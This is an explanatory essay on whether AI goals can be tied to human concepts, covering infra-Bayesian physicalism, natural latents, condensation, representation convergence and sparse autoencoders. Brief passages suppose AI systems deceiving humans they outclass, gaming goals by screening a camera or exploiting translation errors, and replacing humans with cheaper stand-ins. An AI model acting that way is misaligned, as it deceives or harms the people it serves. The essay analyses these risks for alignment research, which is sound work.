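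The agent has joint beliefs about the physical universe and the outputs of programs. To judge whether the universe runs a program, it considers how the universe would look if the program's output were different. Suppose the agent hasn't worked out 7 × 9, and a coin toss decides whether someone enters it into a calculator. Whether the answer were 63 or 42, the screen would show that answer with probability 0.5 and otherwise stay blank. The two predictions overlap only on the blank screen, which has probability 0.5, so the agent assigns the remaining 0.5 to the universe running the calculation. If the predictions didn't overlap at all, it would assign a probability of 1.

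Kosoy and Appel call this procedure the bridge transform. The agent also uses it to find itself in the universe by looking for its own program. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if, under that hypothesis, the universe depends on what the agent's program does when its input is a red room. This agent doesn't need the built-in rule that AIXI-atomic needed to connect its universes to its webcam.

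In Kosoy's example of a paperclip maximiser, the designers choose a model of physics in which they can define paperclips, and the agent wants the universe to run computations of that model with many paperclips in them. Designers could do the same for diamonds using classical chemistry. If the universe turned out to be quantum, it could still be running the computations that make up the chemistry, so the designers wouldn't have to rewrite the goal. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* adds that the goals of all such agents take the same kind of input, which makes it easy to define when two of them have the same goal.

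The theory assumes computationalism, the view that there is no important difference between a thing and a simulation of it. The agent therefore can't prefer a diamond to a sufficiently detailed simulation of one, whereas AIXI-atomic cared only about diamonds outside the simulation. Kosoy accepts this consequence. Some people would accept simulated happiness, but a jeweller wouldn't accept simulated diamonds. The agent must also know its own source code, and its formal guarantees depend on its memory being reliable.

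Another difficulty comes from the "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them, much as Wyeth and Hutter's agent does with its missing probability. In the original theory, the agent can never be sure that a program isn't running, since a more detailed description of the universe might reveal it. In the worst case, any program the agent would like to prevent is already running, so it has no reason to try. Its goal must therefore obey the monotonicity principle, under which running an additional program can never make things worse. This means the agent can't object to the creation of a suffering person. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the problem follows from infra-Bayesianism itself, under certain reasonable assumptions, and so isn't limited to physicalism.

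*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. Roughly, in the new version a program counts as running only if the agent's beliefs about physics and computation require it, so the agent can be sure that some programs aren't running. Oddly, though, an agent that knows nothing about how physics and computation are connected becomes confident that they aren't connected. The theory also still lacks proofs that such an agent can learn about its environment and perform nearly as well as if it had known the truth from the start.

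Infra-Bayesian physicalism doesn't require the agent's model to have separable beliefs, because the bridge transform takes the whole model as input. The designer must still specify which computations matter. Known chemistry could help the designer do this for diamonds, but nobody knows how to specify which computations are suffering people.

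## Would different minds arrive at the same separate concepts?

Translating a goal between two models would be much easier if both models contained the same concepts. If every good predictor ends up with a latent variable for temperature, and perhaps another for diamonds, designers don't have to build discrete parts into an agent, because it will develop them as it learns to predict. Alignment researchers use the term "natural abstraction hypothesis" for the idea that most minds converge on the same concepts.

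People clearly converge on the same concepts to some extent. As Wentworth and Lorell point out in *Natural Latents* (2025), babies learn new words from a handful of examples. A few examples aren't enough to rule out the thousands of other things "dog" could mean, so babies must already divide the world into things that are likely to have names. But people have similar brains and bodies. An artificial mind might divide the world differently and predict it just as well.

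### When one agent's concept must appear in another's model

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probability to every combination of observations. Each uses a latent variable to explain how the two parts are connected, and their variables may differ. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

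The answer depends on two conditions. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if it accounts for everything the two parts have in common:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Someone who knows Λ learns nothing about one part by observing the other. Λ satisfies redundancy if each part alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, a bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any one patch shows the colour.

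A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a container comes close. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing about one portion from the positions and speeds of the particles in a distant portion.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that when both agents' latents satisfy mediation, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent. Suppose Alice's latent were natural, but some value of Bob's latent were compatible with hers being either "hot" or "cold". Because X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, there would be some chance of X₁ indicating "hot" while X₂ indicated "cold". Redundancy rules this out, because X₁ and X₂ always indicate the same value of Alice's latent. Bob's latent must therefore determine Alice's.

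The converse holds because Bob could use X₁ as his latent. Someone who already knows X₁ can't learn more about it from X₂, so X₁ satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

The two networks for finding diamonds in boxes show what can happen without redundancy. In both, the "diamond" variable explains the whole connection between the camera and the scale, so it satisfies mediation. The variable starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, as much as a fair coin toss. In network A, the camera's reading leaves 0.47 bits and the scale's leaves 0.88, so neither device determines the variable. Nothing guarantees a translation, and the two agents do open different boxes. If each device took a hundred readings of every box, with independent errors, either device alone would almost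 always determine the variable. The agents would then sort the boxes into the same two groups, but they might still disagree about which group to call "diamond".

A natural latent has to leave traces in more than one place. So if a thief can replace the diamond in the vault with glass without changing anything an agent observes, the theorem gives no reason to expect two agents to agree about whether the diamond is there.

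The theorem also does not guarantee that an agent holds the concept as a separate belief. If Bob's latent is X₁, a complete record of what he saw in one part of the world, then Alice's concept is a function of that record, but no separate piece of the record need correspond to it. Similarly, once AIXI's actions are fixed, a program determines every observation, so it satisfies mediation, and any natural latent is a function of the program. A designer could find the latent's value by running the program and applying f₁ to its predictions of X₁. But if X₁ comes from a camera, the agent can achieve a goal defined this way by putting a screen in front of the lens. The screen breaks the usual agreement between X₁ and X₂, and the theorem does not determine the latent's value when they disagree.

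### Two halves of a run of coin tosses

Few latents are perfectly natural, so the approximate case matters more. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol tosses a coin 2,000 times. The coin's bias (its chance of landing heads) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. X₁ is the first 1,000 tosses and X₂ is the rest. The tosses are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly.

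Each half also gives a fairly accurate estimate of the bias. If 640 of the first 1,000 tosses are heads, the bias is probably within 0.03 of 0.64, and the second half will give a similar estimate. But no finite number of tosses determines the bias exactly, so the bias doesn't fully satisfy redundancy.

A coarser latent does better. Suppose Carol records only whether most of the tosses in a half were heads. Someone who has seen the second half will have, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first half was mostly heads. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within 0.03 of 0.5. These coins make up about 6% of the possibilities, and the two halves of their tosses often have different majorities.

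In the approximate version of the theorem, if one latent satisfies mediation with error ε₁ and another satisfies redundancy with error ε₂, the first determines the second to within ε₁ + 2ε₂. Here, the coin's bias determines the majority to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

The majority isn't a natural latent either, because it leaves out most of what the two halves have in common. Each half contains about 3.9 bits of information about the other, and the majority accounts for only about 0.9 of them. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth would be a compromise, because finer rounding captures more of what the halves share but makes the result harder to recover from either half.

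These errors are averages, which can hide cases where the translation fails. For a nearly fair coin, the second half is almost useless for predicting the majority in the first. An agent that tries hard to maximise a translated goal might seek out the situations in which the translation is wrong.

The result also depends on how the agents divide up what they observe. One roll of a loaded die gives very little information about how it is loaded, so redundancy fails badly if each of 1,000 rolls counts as a separate part. Wentworth and Lorell therefore treat the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as another. Alice and Bob have to agree on a division like this, and on the probabilities of what they will observe in each part.

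This is a demanding assumption when Bob is an AI that predicts much better than people. But the two only need to agree about some parts of the world, and people already predict many things well. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to protect their concepts against future theories. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world and a new one explains everything that connects them, any natural latent of the old theory is a function of the new theory's latents. A goal about temperature could therefore survive the kind of change that made AIXI-atomic fail.

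### Compression and condensation

Natural latents concern one variable at a time. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) is about how a mind should organise everything it knows. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it with the example of an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

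Suppose the desk serves three villages that share one valley road. For each village, visitors want to know whether the road is open and whether the village's shop is open. If the road and the three shops are each equally likely to be open or closed, independently of one another, there are 4 bits of information in total. The table compares three ways of storing them.

| Villages the visitor asks about | One notebook for everything | One notebook per village | One for the road and one per shop |
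|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Two | 4 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Three | 4 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |

The last arrangement gives the shared fact about the road its own notebook, and so reaches the theoretical minimum for every possible visitor. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation.

Ordinary compression minimizes only the total size, so it can't distinguish the last arrangement from a single notebook. It can also mix unrelated facts together. Suppose a bus is equally likely to be early, on time or late each day. A compressor can number the 243 possible combinations for five days from 0 to 242, which takes 8 bits, whereas storing each day separately in 2 bits would take 10. But in the 8-bit version no bit belongs to any particular day, so someone who wants to know about Tuesday has to decode the whole week. Demski describes compression as making information dense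 and condensation as sorting it into separate droplets.

AIXI is on the compression side of this contrast. It weights programs by length, regardless of how easily one part of a program could be used without the rest. A short program might have well-organised parts, but AIXI doesn't favour it for that. Accurate prediction alone therefore doesn't make discrete concepts likely. A better reason to expect them is a limit on how much information an agent can retrieve or pass along at once, which AIXI lacks. Wentworth and Lorell similarly suggest that predictors with a bottleneck in their processing will tend to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the least information that accounts for the connection between two parts of the world.

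Eisenstat proved that if two sets of latents are both nearly perfect condensations of the same questions, they must approximately correspond. But individual notebooks can still differ. Instead of recording whether its shop is open, each village's notebook could record whether the shop and the road are in the same state. This also takes 1 bit, and a clerk who has fetched the road notebook can work out whether the shop is open, so every question still takes the same number of bits to answer. The theorem guarantees a match only for combinations of notebooks, in this case the village's notebook and the road notebook together. The desk's notebooks would be discrete, but its belief about the road would not be separable, because an engineer who changed the road notebook from "open" to "closed" would also reverse the desk's answer about every shop.

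Some information can't be condensed perfectly. Suppose visitors can ask whether coin A landed heads, whether coin B did, and whether the two coins match. Any two answers determine the third, so the three answers contain only 2 bits of information. But no two answers share any information, so nothing can go in a shared notebook, and a visitor who asks all three questions needs 3 bits of text. Demski also notes that the theory leaves out the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks. The theory assumes that visitors ask several questions at once and that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag, and Demski finds these assumptions hard to justify except by their results.

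The agents also need to care about the same questions. People at a desk who only answer questions about shops would have no reason to keep a separate notebook for the road.

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat gives an example in which the latents are the biases of several dice and each observation is the sum of two rolls. If each die contributes to enough observations, an agent can recover its bias, and two agents will arrive at matching latents. Eisenstat says that less artificial examples would help.

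Sometimes the concepts don't match one to one. Suppose two agents summarise a random walk (a path that goes up or down by one at every step) by recording its position at different times. One agent records step 500, while the other records steps 480 and 520. Neither of the second agent's records matches the first agent's, but together they determine the position at step 500 to within about 3 units. Eisenstat suggests that, in general, each concept in one mind may correspond to a small group of concepts in another. A designer could then still translate a goal, but would have to find the whole group.

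### Dogs, chairs and monogamy

Research on natural latents repeatedly uses gases, coins, trees and dogs as examples, according to *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026). The paper proposes a more varied list, which starts with balls in general and a particular ball named Bluey and ends with monogamy and consciousness. The list is still a plan for future work. Nobody has identified the two parts of the world that a latent for consciousness would have to mediate between, or checked that each part determines the latent.

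A reader of the essay doubts that even an ordinary concept like "chair" is a natural abstraction. Rocking chairs, stools and airline seats look very different, and we group them together because one person can sit on each. An agent with no interest in where people sit would have little reason to do the same.

Another reader suggests honesty as a test. Someone who sets an ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home, but few people would call that person dishonest, because people don't regard ants as partners in communication. If honesty only makes sense between agents of roughly equal standing, a far more capable AI might not think it applies to its dealings with us. The reader worries that training AI to be honest would then be useless.

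### Would an AI share our concepts of ourselves?

Yudkowsky has argued that an AI's thoughts will be alien, and Wentworth thinks this accounts for most of the difference between their views of the future. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth imagines an AI whose ontology has no faithful translation of human concepts, or only an extremely long one. People could not give such an AI human values, or even tell it to do what they mean, because it couldn't represent what they mean. If it had a goal of keeping humans alive, the goal would use the AI's own concept of "human", and the AI might replace us with something that fitted that concept and took fewer resources to maintain.

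Wentworth thinks there is about a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien concepts. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable.

Yudkowsky takes a less sweeping position in his reply in the comments. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, and he expects its concepts for predicting nature to resemble ours. He expects more divergence in concepts about possible actions, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". Whether something is easy depends partly on the mind, and an AI that never experiences effort might have no corresponding concept. He thinks human values are heavily reflective, as is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

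One objection is that an AI's environment includes people, and the AI can predict what they will do more efficiently if it represents what they want, just as someone predicting students' mistakes in a mathematics test benefits from knowing the right answers. What people find easy also affects things like how long they take, what they ask and where they go wrong, so an AI could learn that concept without any experience of effort. The objection is convincing for concepts that matter to human behaviour in familiar situations. It is weaker for what people would want in situations nobody has faced, because there is no behaviour in those situations to learn from.

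It is also unclear which concepts are reflective. One commenter gives "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as examples of non-reflective concepts. Another replies that after a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say a couple was never married, while others would say they had been.

Yudkowsky also raises a separate worry, which he suspects is the larger source of disagreement. Even if an AI's ontology contained a short translation of what its builders wanted, training might not reliably make the AI pursue it. Wentworth replies that this can't be their main disagreement, because he doesn't expect that kind of training to work either.

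### Do trained networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite neural networks as evidence that convergence is already common. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They took 1,024 captioned images. For each one, they found the ten images that a vision model represented as most similar to it and the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to its caption, and counted how many matched. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

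Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with much larger collections. With 1,024 examples, a vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 1% by chance. With 15 million examples, they shared 0.8%. In a small collection, both models might match a car with another car because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in larger collections. Longer captions made the vision and language models more similar, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

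Similarity scores can also be high by chance. Larger models represent each input with more numbers, which raises some scores even for unrelated data. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which for two 30-layer models is the highest of 900 scores. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) measured these effects by shuffling the data so that images no longer went with their own captions. After they corrected for chance, the evidence that whole representations converge largely disappeared, but the models still matched in which examples they placed close together.

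Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies conflict partly because they test for different degrees of agreement. Two models can give every example the same nearest neighbours and still differ on all the distances. With a fixed number of neighbours, a larger collection also tests finer distinctions, which explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues also show that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend kept its original direction when they compared fixed layers instead. They conclude that whether whole representations converge is still an open question.

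Networks may also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. A model with random weights has no concepts, so a high score on this measure is poor evidence of shared concepts.

These similarity measures provide evidence that networks capture similar structure, but even perfect agreement on distances wouldn't show that two networks divide that structure into the same separable beliefs. One network could have separate variables for the positions of the cup and the knife while the other had only rotated mixtures of them, and the two would count as identical under all of these measures.

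### Do models divide the world as people do?

Language models learn from human writing, so they have a better chance than most systems of acquiring human concepts. If their concepts still differ from people's, the concepts of systems that learn mainly from other data could differ more.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 language models a task that psychologists had given to people. For each of 293 abstract nouns, the model listed four properties or situations that came to mind. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory experience and movement, inner states and emotions, social matters, and word associations, then compared the mix for each noun with the human mix. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, while the researchers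 estimated that two groups of people would reach 0.97. A second experiment with different words and categories gave a similar result. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

The models relied heavily on word associations and mentioned inner states and emotions less often than people did. This difference doesn't clearly support Yudkowsky's prediction about reflective concepts, because the correlations for inner states don't stand out. For GPT-5.4, for example, the correlation was 0.26 for inner states and 0.21 for word associations.

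The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate words directly on dimensions such as colour or emotion. The best correlation with human ratings was only about 0.1 below the human ceiling. A model can therefore contain information about how a concept relates to human experience without using it when it answers freely. The presence of this information is encouraging for pointing, but an auditor can't assume that a model normally uses a concept as people do just because it can explain the concept when asked.

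The differences persist even for concrete words. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) collected the examples Italian speakers gave for 187 concrete words, such as "grizzly bear" for "bear". Language models matched people's categories poorly, though the match was better in some subject areas than in others. Google DeepMind (2025) examined a vision model whose internal map of objects had no visible organisation by category. Categories appeared after the researchers trained it further on people's judgements of which of three images was the odd one out. People can evidently teach a network to group things as they do, but this network had not learned to do so just by learning to process images.

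Sometimes a model has learned a distinction that people's list of concepts doesn't include. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the missing concept creates relationships between the familiar ones that can't be made consistent without adding to the list. Their method detects this by comparing a model's representations with human concepts on a particular task, while ordinary measures of distance missed it. An auditor could use such a test to learn that the human list is incomplete.

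Many tests of whether a model shares a concept ask about typical examples, which the model may remember from its training data. In *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) also asked about implausible ones, such as whether an olive is a vehicle. They took objects from a classic psychological study of categories and compared how models and people judged whether each belonged to its own category or to a mismatched one. Some models classed "words" as vehicles or as clothing. They also counted several vegetables as fruit, which may be less strange, since botanists do the same with tomatoes and cucumbers. More worryingly, they classed objects from other categories as weapons. Rane and colleagues show that such differences lead to problematic behaviour in later tasks. A designer who gave a security robot the goal of keeping weapons out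 of a building could check that it recognised guns and knives, and still find it confiscating things that no person would call a weapon.

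## Do neural networks hold beliefs as separate parts?

Whether a neural network could forget one thing and nothing else, as Henry did with his car keys, depends on whether it has separable beliefs. Philosophers were already arguing about this in 1990, when the networks were tiny.

### Seventeen sentences about animals

Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, which they called Network A, to classify 16 sentences as true or false. Ten were true, such as "dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "fish have fleas". Each sentence was encoded as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. Sixteen input units passed the string to four hidden units, which fed a single output unit. Every connection had a weight, and each hidden or output unit had a bias, an extra number that shifts its activity, so training could adjust 73 numbers. Training stopped when the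 output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two sentences it had not been trained on, "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false.

Network B learned the same sentences plus one more, "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's throughout, whereas a stored list of sentences would only have gained an entry. This comparison proves little by itself, since two networks can end up with different weights even after training on identical sentences. The main argument is that when Network A answers, many weights contribute to each answer and each weight contributes to many answers, so no part of the network is the belief that dogs have fur.

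Ramsey and colleagues use Inspector Clouseau to explain why this matters. A butler tells Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. Perhaps only one of these beliefs led him to that conclusion, just as Alice may have gone to her office for only one of her two reasons. In Network A, nothing corresponds to using one stored belief and leaving another idle. They argue that if human memory works the same way, people don't have beliefs as common sense conceives of them.

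One objection is that the beliefs are patterns of activity in the hidden units. "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern 21, 75, 73, 12 across the four units, and other sentences produce other patterns. But beliefs can last for years, as most people's belief that kangaroos are marsupials does, and a pattern lasts only while the network processes the sentence. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but it depends on the same weights as all the network's other dispositions, so Clouseau's two beliefs still can't act separately.

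Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, replies that something can be a distinct cause without being a distinct part at a lower level. Geneticists treat the sickle-cell gene as a single cause, although the gene's chemical structure may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offer a small network as a counterexample to the original argument. According to Egan, one can add or delete a single representation in their network even though it is spread over many connections. A defender of the original argument answered that the features that act separately in this network aren't truly distributed.

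A designer needs to be able to change the network so that it loses one belief and keeps the rest, but the change doesn't have to be confined to a few weights. Because Network B has 73 adjustable numbers and only 17 answers to maintain, there will usually be a small adjustment, spread over many weights, that shifts one answer and leaves the other 16 almost exactly as they were. To find it, the designer needs to know which 16 answers to preserve, and nobody can write out such a list for a language model.

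Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if networks turned out to store each proposition separately in some hidden code. They thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely. Researchers have since developed several ways to look for one.

### More concepts than dimensions

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, so units are poor candidates for separate parts. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022, the parts are directions. If a layer has a thousand units, its activity at any moment is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a concept is a direction in that space. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap.

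Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three concepts, "dog", "tax" and "snow". It can give them three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The reading for a concept is how far the activity extends in that concept's direction. If only "dog" is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for "dog" and −0.5 for each of the others, so a reader who ignores negative values gets the right answer. If "dog" and "tax" are both active at that strength, their readings are both only 0.5. If all three are active, they cancel out and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts are active at once, which is plausible for language, since most passages have nothing to do with most topics.

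This makes concepts separable to a limited degree. An engineer can strengthen "dog" by pushing the activity in its direction, but doing so also lowers the readings for "tax" and "snow". With thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions can be nearly perpendicular, so the side effects on any one concept are much smaller.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It takes an activation x and computes a strength zⱼ for each of a large number of candidate features, with almost all the strengths equal to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as

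x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + b,

where dⱼ is the direction it has learned for feature j and b is a constant. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

In 2023, researchers used this method on small language models and found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. By 2024, others had applied it to much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The features looked like the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues had challenged their critics to find, but a feature for dogs represents only a concept, not the claim that dogs have fur.

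### Do autoencoders find the right parts?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on artificial activations with known features, because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. They made activations with 100 dimensions by combining 3,200 random directions, about 20 at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder with 3,200 features each. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. An autoencoder can evidently rebuild activations fairly well from features that mostly don't match the true ones.

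Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while fixing some components at random values. In one version, the directions could move only up to 37 degrees from their random starting points. These constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for how easily their features could be interpreted, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for whether single features match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 37 degrees leaves a lot of room for learning, so that version wasn't purely random. Still, high scores on these tests don't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

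Another way to check is to train the same autoencoder twice. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). The two runs differed only in their random starting values, but they shared only 30% of their features on Llama 3 8B, the largest model tested. The overlap tended to be higher on smaller models.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) shows that the overlap rises as the autoencoders are trained for longer, so the 30% isn't a fixed property of the model. Its strict standard counts two directions as a match only if they are within 26 degrees of each other. By that standard, overlap reached about 20% after 200 million activations, while a smaller autoencoder reached 31% after half as many.

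In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, to see which features reappeared across runs. They counted two features as the same if their directions were within 46 degrees of each other. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, whereas stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related meanings.

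Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. But each run divided the region differently. The robot had a similar problem with its mixtures of the cup's and the knife's positions. In such a region, a designer can separate a group of concepts from everything outside it, but no one way of dividing the group fits the data better than the others.

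### One point for a whole set of beliefs

Sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that activations consist of many separate features. Some researchers instead work out what an ideal predictor would have to believe, then look for those beliefs in the network.

The training data in this research come from hidden Markov processes. Such a process moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. A simple example repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three steps a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is a 1, it came from either the step that always emits 1 or the random step, which emits 1 half the time, so the observer gives these steps probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The next step is therefore the random one with probability 2/3 and the one that always emits 0 with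 probability 1/3. If the next symbol is also a 1, it must have come from the random step, so the observer knows that a 0 comes next.

At each point, the observer's belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. After a symbol x, the new probability of state s′ is

P′(s′) = Σₛ P(s) · P(x, s′ | s) / P(x),

where P(x, s′ | s) is the probability that the process emits x and moves to s′ when it is in s. With three hidden states, the probabilities must add up to 1, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty about one state.

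In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next symbol of such processes. One process had three hidden states, and its possible belief states formed an intricate fractal in the triangle. The researchers searched the network's 64-dimensional activity for a flat, two-dimensional slice that matched the ideal observer's beliefs, and found one that reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which beliefs went with which inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so it wasn't just a product of the search.

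The network also learned more than it needed to predict the next symbol. In another process, some belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones, and the network represented these states differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and only loosely matched differences between their next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). For this process, the researchers had to combine activity from all the network's layers to find the pattern.

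These networks clearly have propositions in the sense of events, because one can read the probability of any set of hidden states from them. But the result doesn't show that they have separable beliefs, because a single point encodes all the probabilities, much as the household robot's weighted snapshots do.

### Does the network split the point into factors?

Suppose a network has to keep track of N independent yes-or-no facts. A joint representation gives each of the 2^N combinations of answers its own probability, and since these add up to 1, it needs 2^N − 1 numbers. A factored representation stores one probability for each fact, which takes only N numbers. For 30 facts, the joint representation needs more than a billion numbers, while the factored one needs 30.

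Factoring loses no information if the facts are independent. If the keys are in the refrigerator with probability 0.9 and the back door is open with probability 0.2, the probability of both is 0.18, which can be calculated from the other two instead of stored. But suppose two lamps share a switch, so they are both on or both off with equal probability. A factored representation stores 0.5 for each lamp, which implies a probability of 0.25 that only the first is on, when the true probability is zero.

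Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers learn joint or factored representations. They ran five hidden processes side by side, each with a three-dimensional state. At every step, each process produced a symbol, and the researchers gave every combination of five symbols its own arbitrary number from 0 to 431. The network saw only these numbers, with no sign that each stood for five symbols. A joint representation of the beliefs would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and a factored one in 5 × 2 = 10.

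After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The five processes also had nearly perpendicular regions of activation space. These regions took up a total of 14 dimensions when measured separately and 12 when measured together, so they overlapped only a little. The result was similar for networks large enough to hold the full joint representation, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

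Factoring loses no information even when some processes influence others, as long as the network's beliefs about them are independent of one another after it sees each symbol. Networks trained on a chain of processes, each depending on the ones before it, also learned to factor.

The researchers then broke this condition by sometimes replacing the symbol with a random one. The input doesn't show which symbols are random, so each symbol is evidence about either all five processes or none, which links the network's beliefs about them. Factoring now makes the predictions worse. Even so, every network's representation shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps of training. It stayed there when there was only a little noise, but with more noise it later expanded and recovered some of the lost information. Transformers therefore seem to tend to factor even when factoring isn't the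 best solution.

This is good evidence for separable parts, but each part represents a variable rather than a single claim. If a process has three possible states, the network's belief about it is a point in a triangle. An engineer who lowers the probability of the first state has to raise that of the second or third, but can leave the beliefs about the other four processes unchanged. A part corresponds to a single claim only when its variable has two values, as with the diamond in the box.

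The networks in these experiments were also small, and the processes were artificial and mostly independent by design. Shai and colleagues argue that large language models would be under extreme pressure to factor, since a joint representation of everything they track couldn't fit. The count supports this, but it rules out only a complete joint representation. A large model could still represent groups of related facts jointly, and most interesting facts about the real world are related to others.

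### Looking for factors in ordinary language

The hidden variables behind ordinary text are not known, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, generated text with a known one. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activity in one of eight directions at a time. The directions were unrelated, but Jerpelea arranged them in an imaginary ring, and the active direction occasionally changed, always to one of its neighbours. A new network trained on these documents had to infer the active direction from its faint effects on word choice.

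A simple linear readout of the new network's activity matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. However, a control network trained on text that jumped between the eight directions in any order reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the match therefore came from recognising which direction was active, and only a small part from having learned how the variable moves. The experiment shows that a network can track a hidden variable through realistic text, but it planted only one variable, so it can't show whether networks represent several variables separately.

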